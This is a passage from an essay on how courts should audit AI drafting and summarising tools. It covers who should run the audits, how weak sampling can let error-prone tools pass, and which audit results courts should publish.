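The right to publish test results may be the hardest to obtain. According to Ho and Martin, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of other efforts to compare providers. A court that can't get permission to publish should count that against the tool, because other courts won't be able to learn from the test.

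### Who should run the audit

The vendor knows its product best and can test it at low cost, but the vendor also profits when the product passes. The vendor's results are therefore useful for deciding which tools to test but not for deciding which to adopt.

A court has the files, and only it can test its own reviewers in their usual conditions, but it may lack the skills to do so. The Québec court had no AI specialists and couldn't hire any without the Ministry of Justice's approval. It was also reluctant to share details of the assistants with outsiders who could have helped, because it was concerned about judicial independence.

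A university can supply the statistics and is likely to publish the findings, as in the Los Angeles audit of default judgments. But it may also have a stake in the result. Ho, for example, directs the Stanford lab that developed STARA, which competes with the Westlaw and Lexis tools.

A shared body can spread the cost of an answer key over many courts. NCSC already runs a test environment for judges and court staff, which opened in January 2025 as a joint project with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal AI (*AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). Its main tool is based on ChatGPT and keeps data in NCSC's protected cloud, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*.

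Ho and Martin propose that the American judiciary run its own test environment for AI models. Judges could put the same question to several leading models, inspect each model's sources and steps, and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. The system would record the model version and could start with public records only. Stanford runs an equivalent system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models.

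That would be a good place to run audits, but trying out models isn't an audit unless someone sets the answer key and the limits first. The proposal also doesn't cover whether reviewers catch errors or have time to look for them. It would probably be best for a shared body, with university help, to test citations and summaries, and for each court to test its own reviewers and review time. A small court could then avoid the most expensive part.

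### When an audit becomes a formality

Williams's criticism of certificates could apply to audits too. A court might run an audit every year, file the report and keep the tool whatever the result.

The test may also pass tools that make too many errors. Suppose a court wants fewer than 5% of summaries to contain a serious error, so it checks 20 summaries from each tool and passes the tool if at most one contains such an error. A tool that makes serious errors in 10% of its summaries, twice the limit, would still pass 39% of the time. If the vendor can try again with a new sample after each failure, the tool has about a 77% chance of passing within three attempts.

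A court can guard against this by calculating beforehand how often a bad tool would pass, and by reporting every attempt. Someone who doesn't depend on the tool's success should choose the files. The court should also score a deliberately poor set of outputs in the same way. If that set passes, the audit is faulty.

The amount of testing should depend on how much harm a tool's errors could cause. A full audit of a tool that drafts emails about meeting rooms would waste time that staff could spend checking orders. If a court lacks the resources to meaningfully test a tool that drafts orders, it has good reason not to use it.

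### Whether the parties should see the results

Both California courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew that AI had been tested on their cases. The Los Angeles court said it tested only on motions that judges had already decided, although its contract also allows tests on live cases. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge could rely on an AI summary or a partly AI-written order without telling anyone.

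The best argument for publishing audit results is that parties are good at finding errors. They or their lawyers exposed the false citations and quotations in the Georgia and New Jersey orders. If a published audit shows that a tool often states allegations as facts, lawyers will know to check orders for that error. They also need to know that the court uses the tool. They could learn this from a public list of tools and permitted tasks, without a notice in every case.

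A 4% failure rate doesn't show that a particular order is wrong. Judges may worry that losing parties will quote the rate in every appeal, but those parties would still have to identify an error in the order. A more serious risk is that a dishonest lawyer could exploit detailed results, such as a finding that the court's reviewers miss most wrong page references.

The court should publish the tool's version, the task, the sample size, the number of failures of each type, the limits and the decision. It should also publish the overall share of serious planted errors that reviewers caught, but withhold the breakdown by type until it has fixed the weaknesses. It should keep the test files, the planted errors and anything that identifies a reviewer private. The court should publish results for tools it refuses too, because another court may be about to buy the same version.
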